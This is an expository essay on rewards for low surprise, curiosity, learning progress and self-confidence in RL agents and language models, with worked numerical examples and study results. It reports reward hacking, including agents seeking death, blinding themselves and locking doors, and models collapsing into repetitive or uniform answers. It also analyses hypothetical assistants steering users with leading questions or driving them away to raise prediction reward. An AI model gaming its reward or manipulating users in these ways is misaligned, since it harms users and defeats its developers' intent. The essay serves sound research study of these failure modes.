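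Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox arises mainly from a different assumption, that a creature's model has to be an accurate picture of the world. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, can be described as predicting a temperature of 20 degrees. In a cold house this prediction is wrong, and the thermostat turns on the heating until it comes true. It never learns to expect the cold, because its setting controls the temperature rather than describing it. A creature that worked like this would have no trouble leaving a dark room. But the reply still needs a setting that experience doesn't revise, and that setting functions as a desire.

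Even with the right settings, the process the theory describes would have to be fast enough to guide action. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished response to the exchange, points out that in the standard theory each level of the brain passes upwards only its prediction errors. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that your prediction was wrong, you may need many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If it describes the mismatch in full, it is as long as a description of the elephant, and the brain could just as well send that description. Klein accepts that signalling only errors works well for some tasks, such as controlling movement and learning from rewards. But an animal that has to flee from a lion can't wait for its predictions to settle, and a theory of what moves animals to act has to explain how they act in time.

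## Does rewarding improvement, instead of low surprise, remove the problem?

Researchers have built artificial agents rewarded only for avoiding surprise, so the dark-room problem now applies to real systems. Other researchers reward agents for encountering surprises, or for getting better at predicting what used to surprise them. Rewarding improvement avoids the dark-room problem. It also closely resembles RLP's likelihood gain, because both subtract one prediction score from another, but the two rewards diverge when a model can influence what it has to predict.

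### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to play games and control simulated robots with this reward:

reward = log p(new state | summary of the states seen so far in the episode)

After each action, the training program scores the new state against the summary and then adds that state to the summary. In Tetris, the summary is the fraction of time that each square of the board has held a block. The agent sees the summary as well as the board, so it can learn to act in ways that make later states familiar.

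Unlike the likelihood rewards for language models, SMiRL's reward ignores order. If a light strictly alternates between on and off, each moment is perfectly predictable from the last. But the summary records only that the light is on half the time, so each moment has a surprisal of 0.693 nats. SMiRL therefore discourages variety even when it is predictable.

The Tetris board was four squares wide and ten high. Pieces fall whatever the player does, and a careless player's board fills up differently each time. The trained agent played almost perfectly, although it received no reward for clearing rows or surviving. The researchers estimated the entropy of its states at 5.2, compared with 17.1 for a random agent. Agents rewarded for novelty piled up blocks in increasingly varied patterns, and their scores got worse. With the SMiRL reward, agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting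 game Doom, and a simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world resembles these games, because it keeps disturbing an agent that tries to hold things steady. But they also had to block an easier way of avoiding surprise. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible, because each new game starts in much the same state, so the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, so the researchers continued the episode on a fresh board after each loss and kept the old states in the summary. The skilful play therefore shows what the reward produces when the environment is unstable and the agent can't leave it.

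In another game, enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors that move between episodes. The agent accepted more surprise early on while it looked for the doors, then had much less in a safe room beyond them. Like the creature that reads a sign to find the silent tunnel, it explored to reach a quieter place. It found the safe room only when the researchers added a separate bonus for visiting new locations.

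In a stable environment, the same reward can fail to produce useful behaviour. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved. In a second environment, where butterflies flew about at random, it learned to catch them, which stopped them from producing new arrangements. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested the SMiRL reward in a set of four rooms, some empty and others with lights that changed colour at random. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. Facing the wall is a mild version of breaking a sensor, since the lights keep changing but the agent no longer sees them.

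Fickinger and colleagues also trained two policies that took turns controlling one body. They rewarded the first for low surprise and the second for causing surprise during the first one's turn. The first policy learned to go to a dark room, and the second learned to go back to the flashing lights. The first then learned to steer its future observations by locking the door, which made it harder for the second to get back to the lights.

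### The noisy TV

The opposite reward is surprisal, which researchers use to make agents curious. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents weren't rewarded for scoring points, but one version still outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The same predictability led SMiRL's agents to seek death in Doom.

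A reward for surprisal fails when the environment contains noise. Once the agent predicts as well as possible, its average reward is the entropy of what comes next, so it gets the most reward where events are most random. The standard example is a television showing static, which an agent could watch forever and still be rewarded.

Burda and colleagues tested the effect of such a television on an agent in a maze of nine rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward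 hacking, because the agent's prediction error stays high without the agent learning anything of value.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives clearer numbers from a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same pattern, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent that moved at random had an average prediction error of 2.35 in the learnable half. An agent rewarded for prediction error had an error of 7.11 there, because it had spent almost all its time in the random half. Predicting mid-grey for every pixel would have given an error of 7.07, so the rewarded agent had learned nothing useful about the learnable half.

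Other rewards for novelty have a similar weakness. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-seeking agent spent about two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal.

### Learning progress

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward prediction errors that fall over time, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) turns this into a general theory of curiosity. A program that predicts data well can also compress it by giving short codes to whatever it expects. Schmidhuber defines how interesting data is as the rate at which an observer is learning to compress it. Darkness and white noise are both boring, because an agent soon has nothing left to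 learn from darkness and can't learn anything from white noise. The law of gravity, by contrast, is a short rule that lets an observer compress many records of falling objects.

Suppose a creature can choose among three rooms. The first is dark and silent. In the second, a screen shows black or white at random. In the third, a tune plays, and each note is high or low according to a rule the creature has not yet learned. The creature currently gives the right note a probability of one half, and after one more lesson it will give two thirds. The table shows how many nats it would earn per moment in each room under each reward.

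| Reward | Dark room | Random screen | Learnable tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low surprise | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |

Only a reward for learning progress favours the tune. Once the creature has mastered the rule, the tune gives no reward either, and the creature has to look for something new. The information term in expected free energy also falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn.

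Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed rewards of this kind for robots, partly with Frédéric Kaplan. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment with a robot that sits among objects, some of which it can't control. Its hand can push a joystick that moves a toy crane, which can push a ball. If the robot were rewarded only for moving the ball, it would take a very long time to learn, because random movements seldom even touch the joystick. Instead, the robot set its own goals and practised those on which it was improving fastest. It began by moving its hand, and discovered the joystick, then the crane, and then the ball within a few hours.

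Rewarding learning progress has weaknesses too. If an agent is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, memorising a printed page of random digits earns as much as discovering a rule that saves the same number of nats. With an endless supply of such pages, the agent could keep earning reward without understanding anything. It could also be rewarded twice for learning the same thing, if it forgot it while doing something else and then relearned it. Schmidhuber's proposal prevents this double reward by measuring progress over everything the agent has ever observed, so that forgetting lowers the total reward by as much as relearning raises it.

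### Measuring progress in noise

In the grid experiment, Bhaskara and Wang also tested a simple measure of learning progress. The program recorded the agent's error on a pattern, trained the agent's model on that pattern, and rewarded the agent for the fall in error. The final error in the learnable half was 2.94, lower than 7.11 but higher than the 2.35 of an agent that walked at random. Bhaskara and Wang think this happened mainly because a single measurement is unreliable.

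Another reason is probably that training on a random pattern improves the prediction of that same pattern. Suppose a learner has seen a fair coin land heads nine times and tails nine times, so it gives heads a probability of one half. The next toss is heads, with a surprisal of 0.693 nats. After counting that toss, the learner gives heads a probability of 10/19, which would lower the surprisal of the same toss to 0.642. It seems to have made 0.051 nats of progress, and would seem to have made the same amount after tails. But its average surprisal on future tosses has risen from 0.6931 to 0.6945.

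Bhaskara and Wang's own reward comes from adding up all the improvements over the whole of training. The errors in between cancel, which leaves:

reward = error now − error that will remain at the end of training

If error is measured as surprisal and the model can learn everything there is to learn, the second term is the entropy, and the reward is the part of the surprisal that learning can still remove. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it for each cell. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell will show. By step 400, its estimates for the noisy half were within 5% of the correct value. With this reward, the final error was 1.86, and the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random walker. When the researchers supplied the true noise level,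 the final error was 1.74. They have not yet tested the method in anything more complex than this grid.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare successive versions of the agent's model:

reward = error expected from the previous version − error of the current version

A second network estimates the first term from errors recorded before the last update. Both errors come from observations the model had not yet trained on, so memorising a noisy picture doesn't count as progress. Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information the model has gained. Real learning should therefore be rewarded, but the proof doesn't establish whether a large reward always means that the model has learned a lot.

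The method was tested on a simulated car in a valley by measuring how many combinations of position and speed the agent reached. In a noisy version of the task, one of the agent's actions froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers.

| | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
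| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least exploration to noise, but without noise it explored less than several other methods. Its lead in the noisy version is uncertain, with only five runs and a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. The collapse in the last row is easier to interpret. Ignoring whatever the agent can't affect works well against a television that is already on, but fails when the agent can control the television with a remote.

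### Gain when the model can influence the outcome

Suppose that a model rewarded for likelihood gain writes a private thought and then does something that affects what comes next. The baseline sees the context but neither the thought nor the action. Both predictors still face the same outcomes, so the entropy cancels as it does for fixed text:

average gain = baseline's error − thinking model's error

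There is no reward for predicting a broken sensor's constant reading if the baseline also predicts it, and none for a screen of static, because reasoning can't help predict it. In these two cases, rewarding improvement works like rewarding learning progress.

With fixed text, the baseline's error limited the reward, and the model couldn't change that error. Here the model can raise the limit by bringing about outcomes that it predicts well and the baseline predicts badly. The party host whose reward is his margin over a rival earns nothing from an all-song programme once the rival expects it. But he can toss the coin for every item before the party and keep the results secret. The evening is as varied as ever. The rival, who knows only that the coin is fair, has a surprisal of 0.693 nats per item, while the host's is zero.

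In RLP, all the thoughts being compared are scored on the same token, so the baseline's score is the same for each and cancels out of the update. Here, different thoughts can lead to different outcomes, so the baseline's score varies and affects which thoughts the update reinforces. If a developer left out the baseline because it makes no difference in RLP, the reward would change from the gain over the baseline to plain likelihood, which does favour simple outcomes.

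### Three texts

Now suppose the model writes both the thought and the text that follows, which the program scores. The table compares three texts it might write, with all figures in nats. The first is a stock phrase that the baseline already gives a probability of about 90%. The second is ten letters that the model picks at random as it writes. The third is also ten random letters, but the model first drafts them in its hidden thought and then copies them out.

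| | Surprisal without the thought | Surprisal after the thought | Likelihood reward | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0.1 | 0 at best | 0 at best | 0.1 at most |
| Ten random letters | 32.6 | 32.6 | −32.6 | 0 |
| Ten letters drafted in the thought | 32.6 | about 0 | about 0 | about 32.6 |

A likelihood reward is about equally high for the stock phrase and the drafted letters, but a gain reward is more than 300 times as high for the drafted letters. The gain reward also grows with the length of the draft, so a hundred letters would give about 326 nats. A pure gain reward so doesn't lead to the dark room, but it can lead to text that is predictable only to someone who has read the thought.

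This follows from the formula, but nobody has observed it in the experiments described here. For training to produce it, the model would first have to write some thoughts that announce what follows, perhaps just a single word. If the baseline gives an unusual word a probability of 0.001, and the model gives it 0.5 after mentioning it in the thought, the gain is 6.2 nats. A word to which the baseline gives 0.9 can't gain more than about 0.1 nats. The update would favour the unusual word, and could later favour longer and stranger announcements. A large enough additional reward for useful or readable text would work against this.

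The result also depends on whether the baseline learns. If it is frozen, the model can earn the full gain every time by writing the same ten odd letters, because the baseline never learns to predict them. The text would then be monotonous, as in the dark-room problem. A baseline that follows the model would learn to predict the string, so the model would have to keep changing it to earn the same gain.

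If both predictors have learned the true probabilities, the average gain equals the information the thought carries about the text beyond what the context already provides. This is close to empowerment, which Hugessen and colleagues define as the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about its future states. An agent has high empowerment when it can bring about many different outcomes and knows which one each action will produce. In a closed loop, a gain reward favours similar control, with the thought in place of the action.

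The incentive changes if the baseline is also given the action. Suppose the model sends a command to a computer, and the program scores both predictions of the result. If the command is to print ten particular letters, the baseline can predict the result as well as the thinking model, so the gain is about zero. A thought can now help only by working out what the command will do. If the command adds up fifteen numbers, the baseline might give the correct total a probability of 0.01, while a model that did the sum in its thought might give it 0.98, for a gain of 4.6 nats.

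Rewarding improvement would give the model an incentive to choose actions whose results take some thought to predict. That is closer to curiosity, though it might also encourage needlessly complicated commands. This remedy isn't available when the action is the scored text itself, as in the table, because a baseline that had already seen the text would have nothing left to predict.

### A thought's gain is not learning progress

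Learning progress compares a learner before and after training. The gain from a thought compares predictions made with and without some extra computation, possibly by the same network. Either measure can be high while the other is zero.

Suppose a model has finished learning to work out arrival times. For questions like the one about the 9:40 train, it gives the answer a probability of 0.1 before thinking and 0.9 after. Thinking gains 2.20 nats each time, but the model makes no learning progress, because further training doesn't improve either prediction. If it later learns to give the answer a probability of 0.9 immediately, it makes 2.20 nats of progress on immediate prediction, and the gain from thinking falls to zero.

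A gain reward therefore lacks what makes learning progress useful. It doesn't fade when the model masters a skill, so it gives the model no reason to move on to another. Once a model could copy letters reliably, a new draft would earn no learning progress, because each random string would be as hard to predict from the context as the last. But every draft would still earn a gain of 32.6 nats. When the baseline is an older copy of the model, the reward mixes gain with learning progress.

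## What happens when models are rewarded for confidence in their own text?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions without giving them the answers. They reward each response according to how confident the model was while writing it, or how often the model reached the same answer in repeated attempts. The model writes everything that counts towards its score, so this training meets all three conditions for a dark room: each word affects the predictions after it, the reward rises as those predictions become more certain, and the update reinforces the whole response. The researchers chose these rewards to avoid the expense of reference answers, not to study dark rooms, and they hoped that a model's confident answers would usually be correct.

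### Four measures of confidence

The simplest reward is the average log-likelihood of the model's own response:

likelihood reward = average over the response of log p(token | text so far)

This is the kind of reward under which a string of C's beat ten random letters in Byrnes's example. A close relative uses the model's uncertainty before it picks each token, instead of the surprisal of the token it picked:

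entropy reward = −(average over the response of the entropy of the next-token probabilities)

Agarwal and colleagues used both rewards in 2025, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the second. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, chose a measure called self-certainty. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, and the model's own probabilities:

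self-certainty = average over the response of [−(average of log p over the whole vocabulary) − log(vocabulary size)]

The table compares the two measures for a vocabulary of four words.

| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.386 | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.168 | 2.075 |
| 50%, 49.98%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.695 | 3.566 |

An entropy reward is higher for a model that puts 97% of its probability on one word than for a model that splits it evenly between two words and leaves almost none for the rest. Self-certainty reverses this ranking, so it puts less pressure on a model to settle on a single continuation.

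The last reward looks only at final answers. The training program samples several responses to the same question and lets them vote:

majority reward = 1 if the response's final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0

### Confidence in what comes next

The entropy before a word depends on the text so far, so it is the same whichever word the model then picks. In an invented example, a model is about to write "but" with a probability of 80% or "so" with a probability of 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.5 nats. If it writes "but", it will try a new idea in ten tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each, whereas after "so" it will repeat a stock formula in ten tokens with an entropy of 0.1 nats each. The choice affects only the entropy of the later tokens, so a reward for low total entropy would favour "so" by 9 nats.

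The entropy at the fork cancels out of the update, as the no-thought score does in RLP. So, ignoring how some algorithms rescale rewards, an entropy reward makes a word more likely, on average, only through the word's effect on later text. The same is true of self-certainty, so both rewards are incentives to steer. The likelihood reward also favours "but" by 1.4 nats in this example because it is the likelier word, although the later text outweighs this.

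This kind of steering can be useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model might become more certain of its answer by writing out its reasoning in more detail. Once it has written "9:40 plus an hour is 10:40", the next step is easier to predict. But repeating one sentence over and over also makes the next words easier to predict, so the model gets a high reward for that too.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and GSM8K, and on two programming tests.

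| | MATH500 | GSM8K | CRUXEval-O (reading code) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |
| Majority answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |

On maths, rewarding the majority answer worked almost as well as rewarding the correct one. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well on maths but much better on code, which was not included in this training. It also made the model's responses longer, as one would expect if detailed reasoning was making it more certain.

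Much of the gain seems to come from abilities the models already had. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but it had started out producing repetitive text. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the largest gains went to maths models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, although models that followed instructions well improved too. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with first observing that lowering entropy can by itself improve reasoning. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) describes two more results. Gao and colleagues trained a model for ten steps on one unlabelled problem, which can teach a model very little, yet it improved more than models trained on thousands of problems with carefully designed rewards. Agarwal and colleagues lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's entropy as it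 answered, and it matched GPT-4o on a test of scientific programming, although its parameters were unchanged and it had therefore learned nothing.

### Later collapse

The gains don't last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. On competition problems, the model trained with the majority reward at first matched or outperformed a copy trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team tuned four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems, and with less careful settings it could collapse within 20 steps.

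Other models failed sooner. He and colleagues measured how often the majority reward agreed with a reward for being correct. Agreement fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which can happen only if the majority answer is wrong on almost every question. Agreement stayed above 80% for a model of similar size that had already trained on worked reasoning.

The form of the collapse depended on the formula. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, responses became very short. When it was an average over tokens, whether of log-likelihood or of entropy, the model filled its responses with repetition. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 nats each. Adding 900 tokens of a repeated phrase, at 0.01 nats each, cuts the average surprisal from 0.5 to 0.059, so a reward based on the average favours padding. But the padding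 also raises the total surprisal from 50 to 59, which makes the whole response less probable. A five-token reply at 0.5 nats each has a total of only 2.5, so rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short replies. This is good evidence that the reward was shaping the text, because a general decline in the model wouldn't produce short responses under one formula and repetitive ones under another. Self-certainty and the majority reward caused the slowest decline, with no collapse during the first pass through the problems.

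### Why the leading answer wins

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and training samples three responses and rewards those that match the majority. A response of A is rewarded if at least one of the other two is also A, which happens 84% of the time. A response of B is rewarded 64% of the time. The update therefore favours A, whether or not A is correct. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average push towards A in this case is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A. The push is 0.048 when p is 0.6, and it is positive whenever p is between 0.5 and 1.

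Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, offer a general proof that the majority reward drives a model to its most likely answer:

1. Call the most likely answer y*, and suppose it wins every vote. It gets a reward of 1, and all other answers get 0.
2. The gradient of the average reward is a sum over answers. Each answer contributes its probability, times its reward, times the direction of change that would make it more likely. Only the term for y* is left.
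3. For a small update, the change in log p(y*) is therefore approximately the learning rate × p(y*) × the squared length of the gradient of log p(y*).
4. None of these factors can be negative, so log p(y*) never falls. It also can't rise above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to zero, which means that p(y*) converges to 1.

The conclusion doesn't follow from step 4 alone. A probability that goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on rises forever without passing 0.8. In simple cases the gap is easy to fill. If a model has one adjustable score for each of two answers, the squared length in step 3 is 2(1 − p)², so the updates shrink to zero only as p approaches 1. For the more general case, He and colleagues assume that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy for the current reward.

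Step 1 is a bigger simplification. With three samples, B would win 35% of the votes in the example, and a run of early wins could put it ahead permanently. He et al. tested the assumption on four problems, with 1,024 samples for each vote. The winner never changed on any of them, and its share of the responses rose from 6.6–15.1% to 98.5–99.8% in 50 steps.

### Sharpening

He et al. interpret all these rewards as sharpening, in which training makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. This helps if that answer is usually right. Suppose that on 70% of questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, and that on the other 30% these figures are reversed. Its accuracy is 54%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer, so its accuracy rises to 70%. If the wrong answer had been the most likely one on 70% of questions, sharpening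 would have reduced accuracy from 46% to 30%.

Several of the team's experiments support this interpretation. They used the likelihood reward to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The team also compared seven models and found that those that lasted longer under the majority reward tended to gain more from training on correct answers. That makes sense if both depend on how often a model's most likely answer is right.

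More strangely, a model can improve by practising wrong answers. The team chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and after 100 training steps it was wrong on all of them. Yet the model did better on competition problems it had not trained on. It may have learned to give its majority answer more consistently in general, which helps wherever that answer is right.

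Sharpening explains the early gains better than it explains the collapse. If the model simply converged on the answer it originally favoured for each question, its accuracy on the training questions would end up equal to the share of those answers that were right. Accuracy might dip along the way if the model settled on the right answers before the wrong ones, but it couldn't fall to nearly zero unless nearly all the answers it originally favoured were wrong. In the worst collapses, something must therefore have changed which answers the model favoured.

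### One answer for every question

Ding reports that Shafayat and colleagues observed an extreme case in 2025, in which a model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could win every vote by always answering "0".

Ding attributes this to parameters that questions share. In the mathematical model, each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts all the answers the same way, as a general preference for a certain number would. Suppose half the questions favour A at 60% and half favour B at 60%. Their pushes on the shared parameter are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance raises the probability of A by two percentage points on every question, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039, and the net push moves every question further towards A. A shared shift like this grows while the probabilities are between about 21% and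 79%, and shrinks outside that range.

The outcome therefore depends on whether individual questions settle before the shared preference grows strong enough to decide them. With more questions, each one comes up less often and takes longer to settle, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. In one set of simulations, the favourite answer was initially right on 80% of questions. Accuracy stayed near its original level with fewer than about 536 questions, but with more, every question usually ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance.

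He et al. found a similar pattern in a real language model. Over 600 steps, training was stable with up to 128 problems and unstable with 512 or more. The similarity to Ding's numbers is not evidence for the theory, because Ding's threshold ranged from 60 to 8,740 depending on how strongly the questions were linked. Ding ran a better test on a small network that had to decide whether three digits added up to more than three others. The network never collapsed when Ding built it so that no shared push could occur, but almost every run collapsed when Ding added the push back at full strength.

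The reward doesn't favour giving every question the same answer, although this failure resembles a dark room. A model that consistently gives the right answer to each question already earns the full majority reward. The single answer is a side effect of how the parameters change, much like the drift into dull habits that Viteri suggested in a remark about gradient descent. The repetitive text is better evidence of an incentive to steer, because the repetition itself raised the reward.

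### Attempted fixes

Training on few problems is the most reliable way so far to prevent collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with the majority reward on only the 40 problems of the AMC23 competition, improved on those problems and on a second competition without collapsing. This works for adapting a model to a particular test, but not for learning from unlimited unlabelled questions.

Another common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. He et al. found that it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, perhaps because the penalty was weak. With a fixed reward of 1 for the model's most likely answer, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise only to about 80%. He et al. used 0.005, which multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰ and so allows almost complete certainty.

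Ding tried giving the small network a bonus for varying its answers across questions. The bonus stopped it from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned to split the inputs evenly by some feature unrelated to the sums, which made its answers varied but not correct.

Zhang and colleagues reward a response when its intermediate steps point consistently to its own final answer, and add a curiosity bonus for improbable steps. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 68.2% of MATH500, compared with 67.8% when trained with the majority reward and 67.4% when rewarded for correct answers. These are differences of two and four problems out of 500. Training made only one pass through the data, so the experiment can't show whether the method prevents a later collapse.

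He and colleagues had more success with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They asked the model to check its own solutions and rewarded those it accepted. The model began to exploit its own checking around step 200, but recovered and continued to improve. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the model's verdict provided information missing from its confidence.

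### Less varied text is not enough

Rewarding correct answers also makes a model's text less varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reasoning on maths problems. It was 0.150 before training, 0.065 after training with the majority reward, and 0.033 after training on correct answers. A study by He and colleagues also found that training on correct answers lowered entropy, but that entropy fell faster under the majority reward. However, that study used a different model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

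Falling entropy doesn't show that a model is steering, or even that it is getting worse, because a reward for correctness can also lower entropy. Suppose a question has two possible answers. When the model's probability of the right answer rises from 60% to 100%, the entropy of its answer falls from 0.673 nats to zero, whether the rise came from a reward for correctness or from the majority reward. The two rewards differ only when the model's more likely answer is wrong. If the right answer starts at 40%, a reward for correctness first raises the entropy to 0.693 nats, where the two answers are equally likely, and then lowers it to zero. The majority reward usually lowers it from the start.

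Comparing the reward with correctness, as He and colleagues do, shows when a model is becoming confidently wrong, but not how it became confident. It might have become more decisive at the same points in its reasoning, or it might have started writing text in which there is less to decide. To distinguish these effects, researchers could measure the trained model's entropy on both the original model's text and its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model's average entropy on its own text is 0.60 nats per token, and the trained model's is 0.45 on that same text and 0.10 on text it writes itself. Of the total fall of 0.50, greater decisiveness accounts for 0.15 and the change in text for 0.35. Training a copy of the original model on correct answers, and stopping at the same accuracy, would show how much of the change in text happens without any reward for confidence.

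Changing which rewards count towards each token would test the cause more directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the likelihood reward, crediting each token with the log-likelihood of the whole response in the first copy and with only its own log-likelihood in the second. The second copy could still become more decisive, but it would not be rewarded for making later text easier to predict. If only the first copy began to repeat itself, the incentive to make later text predictable would be the likely cause. If both did, sharpening alone could explain the repetition. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

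## What changes when people or an environment respond to the model?

A model rewarded for confidence predicts its own words. In a conversation, the next words come from another person, but the model has influenced them through what it said. Similarly, an agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as clicking a link or running a command, influences the results that follow. Rewarding a model for predicting these responses could lead it to provoke predictable ones. Whether it does depends on which of the model's outputs get credit for the prediction, and on whether anything besides the ordinary training update selects for good scores.

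### A source that answers back

Viteri and colleagues define Markovian training for a whole series of observations, with a new thought after each one. In their definition, each observation comes from a source with these probabilities:

P(next observation | earlier observations)

The model's thoughts don't appear in the formula, so nothing the model writes can affect what it has to predict. This was true of the experiments, which paired one question with one answer, or one passage with its continuation. In a proposed extension to dialogue, the model would write a new thought after each user message, then generate its reply from that thought alone.

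They don't say which text the reward would score. If it scored model replies against good replies in stored conversations, the text would still be fixed. But the definition rewards thoughts for predicting observations, and in a live conversation the observations that arrive are the user's messages. The source then becomes:

P(next message | earlier messages, model's replies)

The model writes its replies from its thoughts, so its thoughts now affect the messages people send back. The paper's reward is a sum over all the observations. If the update credits each thought with the whole sum, a thought gets credit for making later messages easier to predict.

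Suppose a user writes that her boiler has stopped working. The assistant could ask what happened just before it stopped, which has 50 equally likely replies, or it could ask, "It's the pilot light, isn't it?", to which 90% of people say yes and the rest say no. If the assistant knows these probabilities, its average surprisal is 3.91 nats after the open question and 0.33 after the leading one. As with the earlier question about rain, a likelihood reward favours the more predictable reply, here by 3.6 nats. But a reply can't carry more information than its entropy. Identifying the right fault among 20 equally likely ones takes 3.0 nats, and the reply to the leading question can supply at most 0.33, or less if people tend to agree when they aren't sure. The reward therefore discourages the assistant from asking the questions that would give it the most information.

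If the reward is a sum of log-likelihoods, an even better strategy is to get the user to leave, because each message she sends can only lower the total.

Markovian training subtracts the score of an untrained copy of the model. This removes the reward for driving users away, but not necessarily the reward for asking leading questions. The copy writes its own thought, which would have led to a different message, so it predicts replies to a question the assistant never asked. Suppose it assigns "yes" and "no" a probability of 5% each and spreads the rest over other replies. The trained model then scores 2.7 nats higher than the copy after the leading question. After the open question, it scores only 1.4 nats higher if the copy assigns equal probability to 200 replies. The leading question loses this advantage if the copy is also given the assistant's question and can predict how people answer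 it.

Viteri and colleagues suggest that training an AI to foresee more might also improve its values, by which they mean its views on what to do so that everyone together can foresee more. Like the reward, this definition doesn't distinguish between getting better at prediction and making the future easier to predict. For example, two people who ask each other only leading questions will foresee each other's messages very well.

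### The stable forecast and the best forecast

Perdomo et al. (2020) distinguish two possible goals for a forecaster whose forecasts affect outcomes. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that the first one brings about. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when each forecast is judged on the outcomes that it would bring about.

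Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better.

| | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
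| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

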